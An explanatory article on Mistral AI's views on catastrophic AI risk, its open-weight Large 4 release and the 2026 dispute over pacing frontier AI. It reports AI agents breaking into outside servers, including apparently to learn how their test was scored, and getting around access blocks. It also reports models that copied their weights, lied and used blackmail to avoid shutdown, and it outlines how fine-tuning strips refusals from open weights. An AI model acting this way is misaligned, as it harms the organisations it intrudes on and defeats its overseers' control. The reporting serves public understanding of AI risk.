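# Mistral AI's stance on catastrophic AI risk and its safety practices

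## What is Mistral AI, and what does catastrophic AI risk mean?

Mistral AI is a French company that develops large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher who is now its chief executive, founded it in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both from Meta. Observers usually call it Europe's best hope of rivalling the American and Chinese leaders, though its models have generally trailed the top American ones, as Nolan notes in the Fortune article *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (2026). Samsung Electronics led a funding round in September 2026 in which Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

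Some of Mistral's models are free to download and others are not. The first, Mistral 7B, came out in 2023 with open weights, so anyone could download, run and modify it. The current range has two tiers. "Open" models have downloadable weights, while "Premier" models come under a commercial licence, according to *Models and Pricing*, Aalborg University's guide to Mistral's platform. In early October 2026, Mistral's own list gave the Premier label to Codestral, which completes code, and OCR 4.1, which reads scanned documents.

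Mistral Large 4 is the largest of the open models. It has about 1.05 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its output, according to Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026). It uses only a small share of them at each step of the computation, because it consists of 128 specialised sub-networks and uses four at a time, plus one that is always on. Mistral put the active share at 49 billion parameters when it opened a preview on 6 October 2026 through its API, which lets customers send requests to models on the company's servers. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 52 billion for the final version. Mistral says it trained the model from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia processors in its own European data centres. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text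 output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that training took roughly two months and that Mistral planned to publish the weights on 27 October.

They came out two days late, on 29 October. In mid-November, Large 4 was still the newest large general-purpose model in Mistral's *Models Overview*. The company has since released Clipstral, which Clubic's *Mistral ouvre Clipstral, une IA capable de retrouver photos et vidéos* describes as a compact tool for searching images and video. Clipstral has 1.24 billion parameters and generates no text, so it is not a successor to Large 4.

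Frontier AI means a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones in existence. Whether Large 4 qualifies depends on which models it is compared with, because it is near the front of the open-weight models but some way behind the leading closed ones. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, it scored 41% by Mistral's own figures, just ahead of the Chinese open model GLM-5.3 at 40%. Anthropic's closed model Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, according to Nolan.

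### Three routes to catastrophe

Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties or the failure of critical infrastructure. Existential risk is the extreme case, in which AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. An attack that shut down a country's power grid for a month could kill many people, but the country would still recover. The difference matters when reading what Mistral's leaders say, because someone can dismiss human extinction by AI as a fantasy and still worry about an attack like that.

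Both terms describe how bad an outcome is and leave open how it comes about. Writers on the subject commonly separate three routes.

The first is misuse, in which people use an AI system to do harm that would have been harder or impossible without it. The usual worries are cyberattacks and CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Cyber misuse is hard to separate from legitimate security work because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. Before fixing a flaw in a program, an engineer often has to prove that an intruder could exploit it, and that proof is close to a working attack. Mistral reported that the preview of Large 4 scored 82%, the highest score of any model, on a test of this work, which involves reproducing a real vulnerability and then patching it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, two leading closed models, scored near zero because they refused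 the task. The ranking therefore reflects what each developer allows its model to do at least as much as what the model can do.

The second route is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot reliably correct or stop them. This can happen without anyone acting maliciously. A small incident in July 2026 showed part of this pattern, when OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Nobody at OpenAI wanted the break-in, but it was not a catastrophe, and people regained control. The more serious worry is about systems so capable that people would fail to regain control, and people disagree about whether such systems are coming.

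The third route, concentration of power, involves AI systems that work as their owners intend. A government or company with far better AI than everyone else could use it to escape the usual checks on its power, such as the need for willing soldiers, officials and workers. Mistral's commercial pitch addresses a related but milder danger, dependence on a few foreign suppliers. Boursorama's *Un projet personnel de Macron ?* (2026) reports that Mensch, speaking in California on 17 November 2026, promoted what he calls "sovereign AI", with guarantees that customers can keep operating. This concern has a recent basis, since in June a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for nearly three weeks.

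Mistral's leaders do not give the three risks equal weight. They treat misuse as a practical problem and, according to news.at, have conceded that Large 4 could make real attacks easier. They see dependence on a few powerful suppliers as a danger that their products are meant to reduce. They disagree with many others in the field about loss of control, and Mensch has called the extreme risks science fiction.

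Measures against one danger can also make another worse. If Mistral publishes a model's weights, no government can cut off access to the model, whether the user is a hospital that relies on it or a criminal who does.

### What an open-weight release does to safeguards

A trained model is a set of files that hold its parameters, also called weights. The official version of Large 4's weights takes up more than a terabyte. Mistral put them on Hugging Face under a licence that lets anyone retrain the model and use it commercially, but a business that wants to offer it to others as a service needs a separate agreement. Developers of open-weight models commonly withhold the training data, so outsiders get the finished model but can't rebuild it from scratch.

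A closed model stays on the developer's servers, so the developer can log or filter each request, block an account or switch the model off. When users run an open-weight model on their own machines, Mistral sees neither their questions nor the answers, so it cannot monitor use. It also cannot recall the model. If Mistral deleted the files from Hugging Face, every downloaded copy would still work, and a corrected version would help only those who chose to install it. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, presents this as an advantage. He told Nolan that once weights are public, "it's impossible to cut off access".

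Volunteers who work on llama.cpp, a program for running models on local hardware, have already made compressed versions of Large 4, the smallest of which takes up about 298 gigabytes, Spider's Web reports. Hugging Face's team ran the model on a single Apple computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, at about 15 tokens (fragments of words) a second. A gaming PC has perhaps 16 to 32 gigabytes of memory, so casual users can't run the model for now, but a criminal group with money can rent suitable machines by the hour.

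The effect on guardrails, the measures that make a model refuse or that filter harmful requests and answers, depends on where they sit. Some are separate from the model they protect. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes one such filter, a much smaller model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A developer can run such a filter on every request that reaches its servers, but someone who runs the main model at home can leave it out without any technical skill. Mistral warns that the protections on its API do not automatically carry over to self-hosted copies, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

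Other guardrails are inside the weights. During training, the developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests until refusal becomes its habit. These guardrails do travel with the download, and Mistral reports that the released Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests on average, the highest rate it measured among open models. But whoever holds the weights can go on training them. The procedure, fine-tuning, is the same one that a bank uses to adapt a model to its paperwork:

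1. The user collects examples of harmful requests, each with an answer that complies.
2. A training program runs the model on these examples and adjusts the weights slightly, so that the compliant answer becomes more probable and the refusal less so.
3. After enough rounds the model complies with new requests of the same kind as well.

This costs much less than the original training because the model already contains the relevant knowledge of chemistry or software, and the refusals only kept it out of the answers. The user also doesn't have to adjust all trillion parameters, because common methods train a small add-on and leave the rest unchanged. Researchers have removed the refusals from other companies' open models this way. A shortcut that requires no training is to find the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and suppress it.

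The 96.6% refusal rate therefore applies to Large 4 as Mistral released it and is little guide to how a deliberately altered copy would behave. Developers could remove dangerous material before training, which leaves a gap in the model's knowledge that is harder to reverse than trained refusals. This approach is awkward for cyber skills because Mistral's customers are paying for them.

As late as October 2025, Mistral described its open models as "not tuned for safety" in *Model weights*, a page of its technical documentation, and left moderation to users. A year later, it was advertising Large 4's built-in guardrails.

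One can accept all of this and still argue for open release. Attackers also get past the guardrails on closed models by rewording their requests, and strict guardrails can block defenders. When Hugging Face's staff responded to the July break-in, they first turned to Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work, and they finished the job with an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Withholding a single model may also achieve little. If GLM-5.3 is already free to download and about as good at coding, withholding Large 4 would barely hinder an attacker. That argument is strong for a model that trails its rivals, but it gets weaker as the model improves. It fails for the first open model to acquire some dangerous ability, which is the position Mistral says it is working towards.

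### Safety frameworks and red teaming

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for, which thresholds it treats as intolerable, and what it does when a model comes near one. For example, a developer might write that if a model gives an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon, it will not release that model until stronger safeguards are in place. It helps to decide this in advance because once the model exists and a launch date is near, everyone involved has reasons to find the results reassuring. A useful framework is therefore specific enough that an outsider could tell whether the company had kept to it. Deciding in advance matters even more for open weights, because the publisher can't effectively restrict access after uploading them, while the developer of a closed model can do so the same day it discovers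 a danger.

Red teaming provides some of the evidence that a framework needs. Testers deliberately try to make a model produce harmful output, to find its weaknesses before someone else does. They may disguise a request as fiction, split it into innocent-looking parts, or set the model to work on a realistic target and see how far it gets. A successful attempt proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, because the next tester may have more time or a better idea.

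Mistral did some of this with Large 4. It said that in the three weeks between the preview and the release of the weights, it was red-teaming the model with cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities, and that it gave them a version with reduced moderation. Reducing moderation is sensible for a model about to become public, since it brings testers closer to what a determined attacker would have. But Mistral kept training the model during those weeks, and its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 28% to 41%. Unless the testers repeated their early tests at the end, some of those tests were run on a weaker model than the one on Hugging Face.

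Mistral has signed two documents that centre on frameworks and tests of this kind. The Seoul commitments are voluntary safety promises that AI companies made in May 2024. The EU code is a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists loss of control among the risks that developers of the most capable models have to assess, and Mistral signed it although its chief executive regards the extreme form of that risk as science fiction. Mistral could have signed both documents out of concern about misuse, without believing that AI might escape human control.

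## Why do Mistral's leaders doubt that AI could escape human control?

Since at least early 2024, Mensch has dismissed the idea that AI could escape human control, but his reasons have varied. At first he said the idea was too vague to study. By autumn 2026 he was saying that people can always switch the machines off, and that recent accidents with AI agents (programs that carry out a chain of steps on their own) came from careless engineering.

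### What Mensch and Lample have said

In early 2024 the investor Elad Gil interviewed Mensch in front of an audience at the design company Figma and published the conversation as *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*. Mensch complained that people were mixing up several debates. He said existential risk was "ill defined" and had little scientific evidence behind it. He also thought there was no good evidence about bioweapons made with the help of language models. He wanted people to concentrate on building products that companies can control and evaluate.

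That April he told the New York Times more bluntly that the industry's fascination with AGI was "very religious" and that the talk was really about "creating God" (Hogg, 2024, *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI*). He added that, as a strong atheist, he did not believe in AGI. In June 2025 he named "deskilling" as the bigger danger, meaning that people who let AI do their thinking may lose the ability to do it themselves.

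Mensch made the remark about science fiction on 20 February 2026, when Le Monde and the radio station France Inter interviewed him at the AI summit in New Delhi. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the summit that "true superintelligence" could appear within a couple of years, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently published a long essay on the dangers of advanced AI. "Those extreme risks are still science fiction," Mensch said, according to Le Monde's *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*. He argued that the real risk in the near future was AI's influence on how people think and vote.

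At its first AI conference in Paris, on 28 May 2026, Mistral announced that it was now working on AGI itself. When the news agency AFP asked Mensch whether this might create an out-of-control AI that endangered humanity, he said the idea made "absolutely no sense" because Mistral always deploys its systems where people can unplug them (Boursorama, *IA et défense*, 2026). In the same week Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, said that the world would probably see AGI or superintelligence "very soon". He worried that Europe might not have access to it, according to Gizmodo's *Mistral CEO Says the Pope's Comments Are a Big Problem*.

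By autumn, agents from several American companies had broken into other organisations' computers. Mensch told CNBC on 29 September that agents with many tools can "do things that you do not expect" (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). He proposed containing them, and said that Mistral gives its business customers systems for monitoring their agents.

He told France Inter on 8 October that AI "is still software" and runs on physical equipment that its operators can disconnect. He blamed poor design and supervision for recent cases of agents going beyond their instructions, and did not think the agents had shown any ability to act independently of their developers. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reported these remarks, along with his view that the concentration of AI in a few companies is a more serious risk.

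franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026) reported that Mensch also accuses his American rivals of spreading fear to hold back competitors. Even if that is their motive, their warnings could still be correct, so his arguments about the technology need checking separately.

### Is AGI too vague to worry about?

A forecast is useful only if people can later tell whether it came true. In April 2024, Elon Musk predicted that AI smarter than any one human would probably arrive around the end of 2025. That date has passed, but nobody can settle whether he was right because there is no agreed test.

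Estimates of the chance of catastrophe have the same weakness. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics and is one of the best-known researchers to warn about AI, has put it at about 20%, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*. This figure is one expert's judgement, because there is no record of earlier superintelligent machines from which to calculate it.

Mensch's argument is also compatible with fast progress, since one can expect AI to improve quickly at many tasks and still see no reason to think it will become a single mind that outwits everyone. When Gil asked him when models would beat people at most white-collar tasks, he said they already beat people at a few, and that things would look very different in three years.

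The case for worrying about loss of control doesn't depend on the term AGI, which weakens this objection. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, told AFP in September 2026 that the danger lay in agents that can choose how to carry out a task and can get through companies' cyber defences. His remarks appear in La Gazette France's *"On perd le contrôle", met en garde le pionnier de l'IA*. Researchers can measure both abilities without first agreeing on what general intelligence is. OpenAI's agents showed the second when they got into Hugging Face's servers, whether or not they counted as AGI.

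Hinton also expects machines to overtake people, for a reason that doesn't depend on a definition. At a Paris conference in 2025, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI*, he argued that people pass on what they know in small pieces, by talking and writing, while AI systems can synchronise trillions of bits at once. This is a decent argument that machines will learn faster than people, but it doesn't show that people will be unable to control them.

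The comparison to religion is about why people believe in AGI, and people can be right about a technology for bad reasons. It has also become awkward for Mistral since the company announced that it was trying to build AGI. Mensch described the goal to AFP in commercial terms, as making the most intelligent systems possible so that they have the greatest effect on businesses, which fits his dislike of grand talk. Lample's statement that he expects AGI "very soon" is harder to reconcile with the 2024 argument, because he can only expect it if the term has a definite enough meaning.

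AGI is a vague concept, which is a good reason to distrust precise dates and percentages about it, but not to ignore AI agents that already exist.

### Can people always pull the plug?

A model needs a processor to run it, and the processor needs electricity, plus a network connection to affect anything outside the building. Whoever runs the data centre can cut off both. Large models also need a lot of hardware, and even a compressed copy of Large 4 is far too big to spread through ordinary laptops as a computer virus does. A copy that escaped would have to run on expensive machines, whose owners would have a good chance of noticing.

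Independent experts accept much of this. Nicolas Papernot, a computer-security specialist at the University of Toronto, told AFP that whoever deployed an AI can stop it by cutting off its computing power (*Environnement confiné, "kill switch", conséquences*, published by Boursorama). Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, thinks an emergency stop is feasible in theory and in practice as long as the system stays inside its operator's environment.

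Abbass and Papernot both think that an AI gets harder to stop once it can act on other machines. An agent may have permission to change files or run programs there, and switching it off doesn't undo those changes or stop those programs. Abbass says that if the agent has spread across several systems, its operators first have to work out which parts to cut off. Papernot gives the example of an AI-driven worm, a malicious program that copies itself using the resources of the machines it infects. The worm wouldn't have to disable anyone's power switch, but defenders would have to stop every copy at the same time, device by device. It would be harder to build than it may sound, because it would need either a fairly small model or a supply of powerful servers.

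A switch is also useless if nobody knows it is time to use it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI could have disconnected the agents at any point in that week, but it did not know that it should.

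Detection could also get harder if AI systems acted to avoid being shut down. In a 2025 presentation, Bengio listed tests in which leading models tried to avoid shutdown or replacement. In one case, models learned that a new version would replace them, copied their own weights over the new version's files, and then lied about it. In another, a model used blackmail to avoid being shut down. Researchers designed these situations to see whether models could behave this way, so the results don't show how often it would happen in normal use. But they are evidence against the assumption that an AI system will always let its operators switch it off.

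In an interview with La Gazette France, Bengio also raises the less technical problem that AI may form bonds with individual people and persuade them to act in ways that suit it. Someone who controls the off switch might then be unwilling to use it.

The French research institute Ifri scheduled a public dialogue between Hinton and Mensch for 8 June 2026, eleven days after Mensch told AFP about unplugging. According to the announcement, *AI and Systemic Risks*, they were to discuss how to anticipate and reduce AI's systemic risks internationally. In 2025, Hinton had compared today's AI to a tiger cub, according to Digital Watch. Being able to handle a cub easily is no evidence that anyone will be able to handle the grown animal. If the comparison is right, our ability to unplug current systems is little evidence that we could unplug later ones. But the comparison holds only if AI will grow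 into something dangerous, which Mensch denies.

People could lose the ability to switch AI off without any machine rebelling. Altman has described a future in which people hand over their decisions to far more capable systems, on purpose or by accident, and then cannot take them back, according to TechRadar's *« Nous ne pourrons pas reprendre le contrôle »*. If a country's hospitals and banks came to depend on AI agents, its government could still cut the power, but doing so would cause a disaster of its own. In the AFP article on Boursorama, Papernot says something similar about disconnecting all computing power, which he thinks is possible but enormously costly. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, is closer to Mensch. He thinks talk of kill switches encourages a "metaphysical" fear of machines with a will of their own. But he too regards growing dependence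 as the concrete danger, and says people can always stop the machines and, at the same time, cannot.

Mensch told AFP that "we" always deploy models where they can be unplugged, and this may well be true of Mistral's own servers and its customers' systems. But companies like Mistral also release open weights, and once a stranger has downloaded a copy of Large 4, the stranger can shut it down but Mistral can't. That is enough protection if an agent goes astray by accident and its owner notices, but not if the owner wants it to do harm.

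The off-switch argument is therefore strongest in the case Mensch's customers care about, where a company runs an agent on its own machines and monitors it. The argument weakens as agents gain access to more systems and people come to rely on the agents.

### Bad engineering and loss of control

The details of the recent incidents often support Mensch's view that design and supervision were to blame. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that agents in its cybersecurity tests had entered the real systems of three organisations. TecnoAndroid's *Mistral AI attacca OpenAI e Anthropic* reports that an outside company had misconfigured the test environment, so a network that should have been isolated had a path to the internet. The models were doing exercises that required them to find and exploit weaknesses, and they had been led to believe they were working in a simulation. Most of what they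 did was therefore what their testers had asked for, but directed at the wrong targets, and it can be explained without supposing that the models rebelled. Anthropic responded by strengthening its isolation, monitoring and outside review, which is roughly what Mensch recommends.

One detail fits his explanation less well. According to Senior Actu's *L'IA pourrait nous tuer, dit un lanceur d'alerte*, one of the Claude models continued its attack after concluding that the target was probably a real company. The configuration error explains how the model could reach the company, but not why it continued.

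The Hugging Face case is more serious because OpenAI's agents got out even though it had tried to keep them isolated. METR, a research organisation that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, examined the case in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Senior Actu gives the widespread explanation that the agents were looking for the answers to their test, but METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test's scoring program worked.

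Mensch can reply that better isolation would have prevented all of this by keeping the agents away from one another and from the internet, and he is probably right. But the barriers failed because the agents themselves worked to get past them. Even if the weak barriers were the developers' mistake, developers still have to deal with agents that try to get around them.

Bengio had warned about something similar five months earlier. He chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which he published with Clare, Prunkl and other colleagues that February. More than 100 experts reviewed the evidence for it, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated its advisory panel. Bengio presented the report in New Delhi on 20 February, the same day Mensch called extreme risks science fiction there. He singled out agents that run for long periods, use passwords and the internet, and interact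 with one another. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level*, he said these developments reduce human oversight. In July OpenAI's agents interacted with one another and escaped oversight in much this way. That supports the report's warning about agents, but it doesn't establish that such incidents will grow into catastrophes.

An agent has also misbehaved outside a hacking exercise, which makes it harder to blame the test environments. On 18 June, an experimental OpenAI agent got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Its task was to collect figures on health care, and nobody had asked it to break into anything. When the portal blocked its access to some of the information, it found a way around the barrier, TecnoAndroid reports. The damage was small. The data were aggregate figures, and the Australian government found no sign that personal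 information had leaked.

OpenAI's decision in late September to drop the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra supports the same conclusion. In internal tests, the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor and sometimes continued a task without the user's consent. Because the model learned this behaviour in training, better containment could limit the harm but not remove the cause.

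The claim that AI "is still software" is true but misleading here. In an ordinary program, an engineer can look for the faulty line and correct it. A language model's behaviour comes from its training and depends on billions of parameters, so no single line contains the fault. Developers can train the model further and test it again, but they can't be sure they have removed the fault. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic before he resigned in September, told New York's city council that nobody yet knows how to control these systems. Many of his colleagues would be less alarmed, but his judgement concerns the engineering that Mensch's argument relies on.

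Bad design is one possible cause of loss of control, though Mensch presents it as an alternative. A driver whose badly made brakes fail has lost control of the car, even though the manufacturer is at fault and the car doesn't want anything. When Bengio calls agents autonomous, he means that they can carry out a task by themselves and choose how to do it. He doesn't have to claim that they have a will of their own, so showing that they lack one doesn't answer him.

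Mistral also advertises this kind of autonomy. In the France Inter interview where he described AI as software, Mensch praised Large 4 for being able to work on tasks for "hours and hours", according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). Customers pay for an agent that needs little supervision, but a mistake can go unnoticed for longer when they supervise it less.

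Mensch's claim would be stronger if it were that competent engineering would have prevented these incidents and will still prevent such incidents as models improve. This is the main point of disagreement, and the record so far fits both sides. Senior Actu reports that Google and Meta have had to admit similar incidents, so at least four rich companies with experienced staff have failed to contain their agents. Mensch can attribute this to widespread negligence by companies in a hurry, while his critics can answer that containing agents is probably difficult if so many capable teams have failed to do it.

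### What changed between 2024 and 2026

He saw little evidence for loss of control in 2024 and still rejected the idea in 2026. In February he said that extreme risks were "still" science fiction, which leaves open that they might one day be real, but in May he told AFP that the idea made no sense at all.

Mensch's view of misuse has changed. In the interview with Gil, he said that generating text is "never an enabler of very harmful behavior". Two years later he told a French parliamentary inquiry that modern models can orchestrate cyberattacks, find vulnerabilities and suggest ways to exploit them. He added that Mistral's own models could find the same flaws as Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military*. Models had improved a great deal by then, so he may have been right to change his mind.

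Mistral has clearly changed its position on AGI. Its chief executive, Mensch, didn't believe in AGI in 2024, but the company now has a research programme that aims at it. It is less clear that Mensch has changed his mind, since he may now use "AGI" to mean something more modest, a very capable business tool.

The biggest change is in how Mensch supports his view on control. In 2024 he could point to a lack of evidence. Since the incidents of 2026, he no longer denies that agents do unexpected things, but argues about why they happen and how to prevent them. This makes his position easier to test than the claim that belief in AGI is religious, which nothing an agent did could have refuted. If agents still get out when a careful company isolates and monitors them well, the claim that good engineering is enough will be hard to defend. If the incidents stop as companies tighten their controls,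 Mensch will have been largely right about this generation of agents.

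## Why does Mistral reject calls to slow down?

Mensch thinks good engineering can keep AI agents under control, so he sees little reason to develop AI more slowly. When the heads of the leading American companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, he refused to join them and questioned their motives. He argues that talk of catastrophe helps those companies keep their lead. He thinks the more serious danger is that two or three of them will control a technology that whole economies depend on.

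### The dispute of September 2026

On 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", Simon Willison reports on his blog. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. According to Clubic's *Les patrons de l’IA veulent ralentir la course*, they argued that no company could slow down alone without giving its competitors an advantage.

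Amodei signed that letter, and on 12 September he published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because companies were using AI to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). Second, the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers controlled by one attacker.

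This was a change of mind. In January, Amodei had considered a slowdown fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless, according to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. By September he thought that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used them to study and correct the behaviour of current models. He said that pacing did not mean halting training, and proposed three steps:

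1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help to assess the training process as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Competition law gets in the way of such agreements, so governments would have to help.
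3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The Indian Express reports that Amodei imagined a series of checkpoints. A model would pass one only if its alignment (how reliably it does what people want) was certified as good enough for its level of capability. Governments might also limit the computing power used for training, or companies' internal use of AI to improve AI.

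Altman agreed with Amodei the same day and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the plan. Mensch replied only "Don't pace", according to TecnoAndroid. Mistral told Reuters that "some incumbents" were using the moment to consolidate.

On 29 September, the day after OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Mensch called the American debate "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors" on CNBC, Constantin reports. Mistral had no plans to slow down. He described the American companies' lead as "not extremely large" and expected Mistral's next generation of models to close much of the gap.

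Others also rejected the plan. Donald Trump answered that whoever wins in AI wins. Jensen Huang, then the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a conference to "run as fast as you can", according to Antena 3's *Război între Anthropic și Nvidia pe tema AI*. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told tech companies to stop pretending that their motives were "purely altruistic". The Chinese newspaper Global Times described the plan as an attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

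Mensch kept to his position through the autumn, but increasingly addressed European governments. In September, senior EU leaders had favoured building applications on foreign models over competing at the frontier. *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports Mensch's warning that Europe would be left with "leftovers" if it gave up. In early November he told a summit in Berlin that building anything significant on other people's models was a "complete trap", according to DCNews' *CEO-ul unei companii AI avertizează*. On 13 November he asked the heads of the 27 EU governments, meeting in Dublin, for speed, funding and close coordination. Boursorama's *IA* (2026), an AFP article, adds that Mistral still regarded the calls for a slowdown as an American tactic to secure a technological lead.

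### How warnings could protect the leaders

Mistral's complaint draws on the economic idea of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules that serve its own interests instead of the public's. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* traces the idea to the economist George Stigler, who argued half a century ago that industries generally acquire the regulation that governs them. Competitors and politicians accuse the American companies of seeking regulatory capture, and so does Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at TU Darmstadt.

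In AI, leading companies might warn that their technology is dangerous, and a government might respond by requiring tests, audits and reports. Much of the cost of complying would be the same for a company of any size. If it were €25 million a year, a company with €20 billion in revenue would spend about 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while a challenger with €500 million would spend 5%. The challenger would fall further behind even if the warnings were sincere and the rules sensible.

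The coordination among democracies in Amodei's plan would also need waivers from antitrust law, which normally stops competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. This looks worse than ordinary red tape because customers could get slower improvement and less choice while the companies' positions stayed safe. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes this its main argument against him, and adds that the evaluators he favours are too close to Anthropic. METR received part of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years.

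Amodei had answered the charge of regulatory capture before he wrote the essay. In August he said that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones, Fortune (2026) reports. Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs, or apply only to the most capable models. The newsletter The Code archived an X post that closely matches this account. According to the post, Anthropic wants pacing to restrain the very best models without constraining developers who are catching up, which "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs and helps challengers".

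His September essay is hard to reconcile with that promise. In it he told American readers that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". If the leaders keep their advantage, the challengers haven't gained much, so the quotation strongly supports Mensch's position.

Who would gain depends on whom the rules bind:

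| Who has to slow down | Likely effect on Mistral |
|---|---|
| Developers of the very best models | Mistral can close the gap until its own models reach the limit |
| All American frontier companies | Mistral can continue at full speed, and so can Chinese developers |
| All frontier companies in democratic countries | If Mistral counts as one, it may stay about as far behind as it is |
| Every developer, with the same tests and paperwork | Mistral carries a heavier burden than its larger competitors |

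Amodei has at different times supported versions of the first three. He has backed restraining the best models and coordinating among democracies, and in September he wrote that regulating all American frontier companies was the most effective method, according to The American Conservative. Mensch's objection is a good one against coordination that would freeze everyone's position. It is much weaker against a rule for the most capable models, because Large 4 is some way behind them.

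Journal du Net reports that by 9 October, Mensch was saying Mistral would catch up with the American giants within months. If he is right, a limit on the best models would soon apply to Mistral too. Otherwise, it would hold back OpenAI and Anthropic but not Mistral, which would give him a commercial reason to support it.

In late November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* turned his plan into proposals for American legislation (Amodei, 2026). The law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit that prevents full recursive self-improvement, and pace the frontier more generally. Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they have followed the rules. A company that wanted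 regulation to protect it would normally prefer a single national rule that shielded it from state laws and lawsuits. His proposals therefore count against the simplest version of the capture charge, though a rich company can cope with fifty sets of state rules more easily than a small one can.

### A warning can be self-interested and true

A company can profit from warning about a risk even if the warning is true. Mensch's suspicion is therefore a good reason to look for evidence that doesn't come from the companies, and some exists. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack independently, and Bengio and Hinton have no lead over Mistral to protect.

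The evidence on the leading companies' motives is mixed. They have made some sacrifices that marketing wouldn't explain well. OpenAI paused some of its training and dropped a model release. Clubic reports that Altman also postponed OpenAI's flotation until after 2026, saying it would be unwise to go public with so much going on in safety. Anthropic did not delay its flotation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when he asked everyone to slow down.

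Mistral has just as clear an interest in opposing a slowdown. It raised its €3 billion that same September, and CNBC reported that the money would go into data centres, computing power and bigger, faster models, according to Newstream's *Evropa může skončit jako digitální kolonie USA a Číny, varuje šéf Mistralu*. Investors were backing a company that intends to catch up, and an agreement to slow down would have made that investment less attractive within weeks, unless it exempted Mistral. Mensch said in California on 17 November that the company is also preparing to go public, though not this year (Boursorama). If self-interest were enough to discredit a view of AI risk, it would discredit Mensch's as well as Amodei's.

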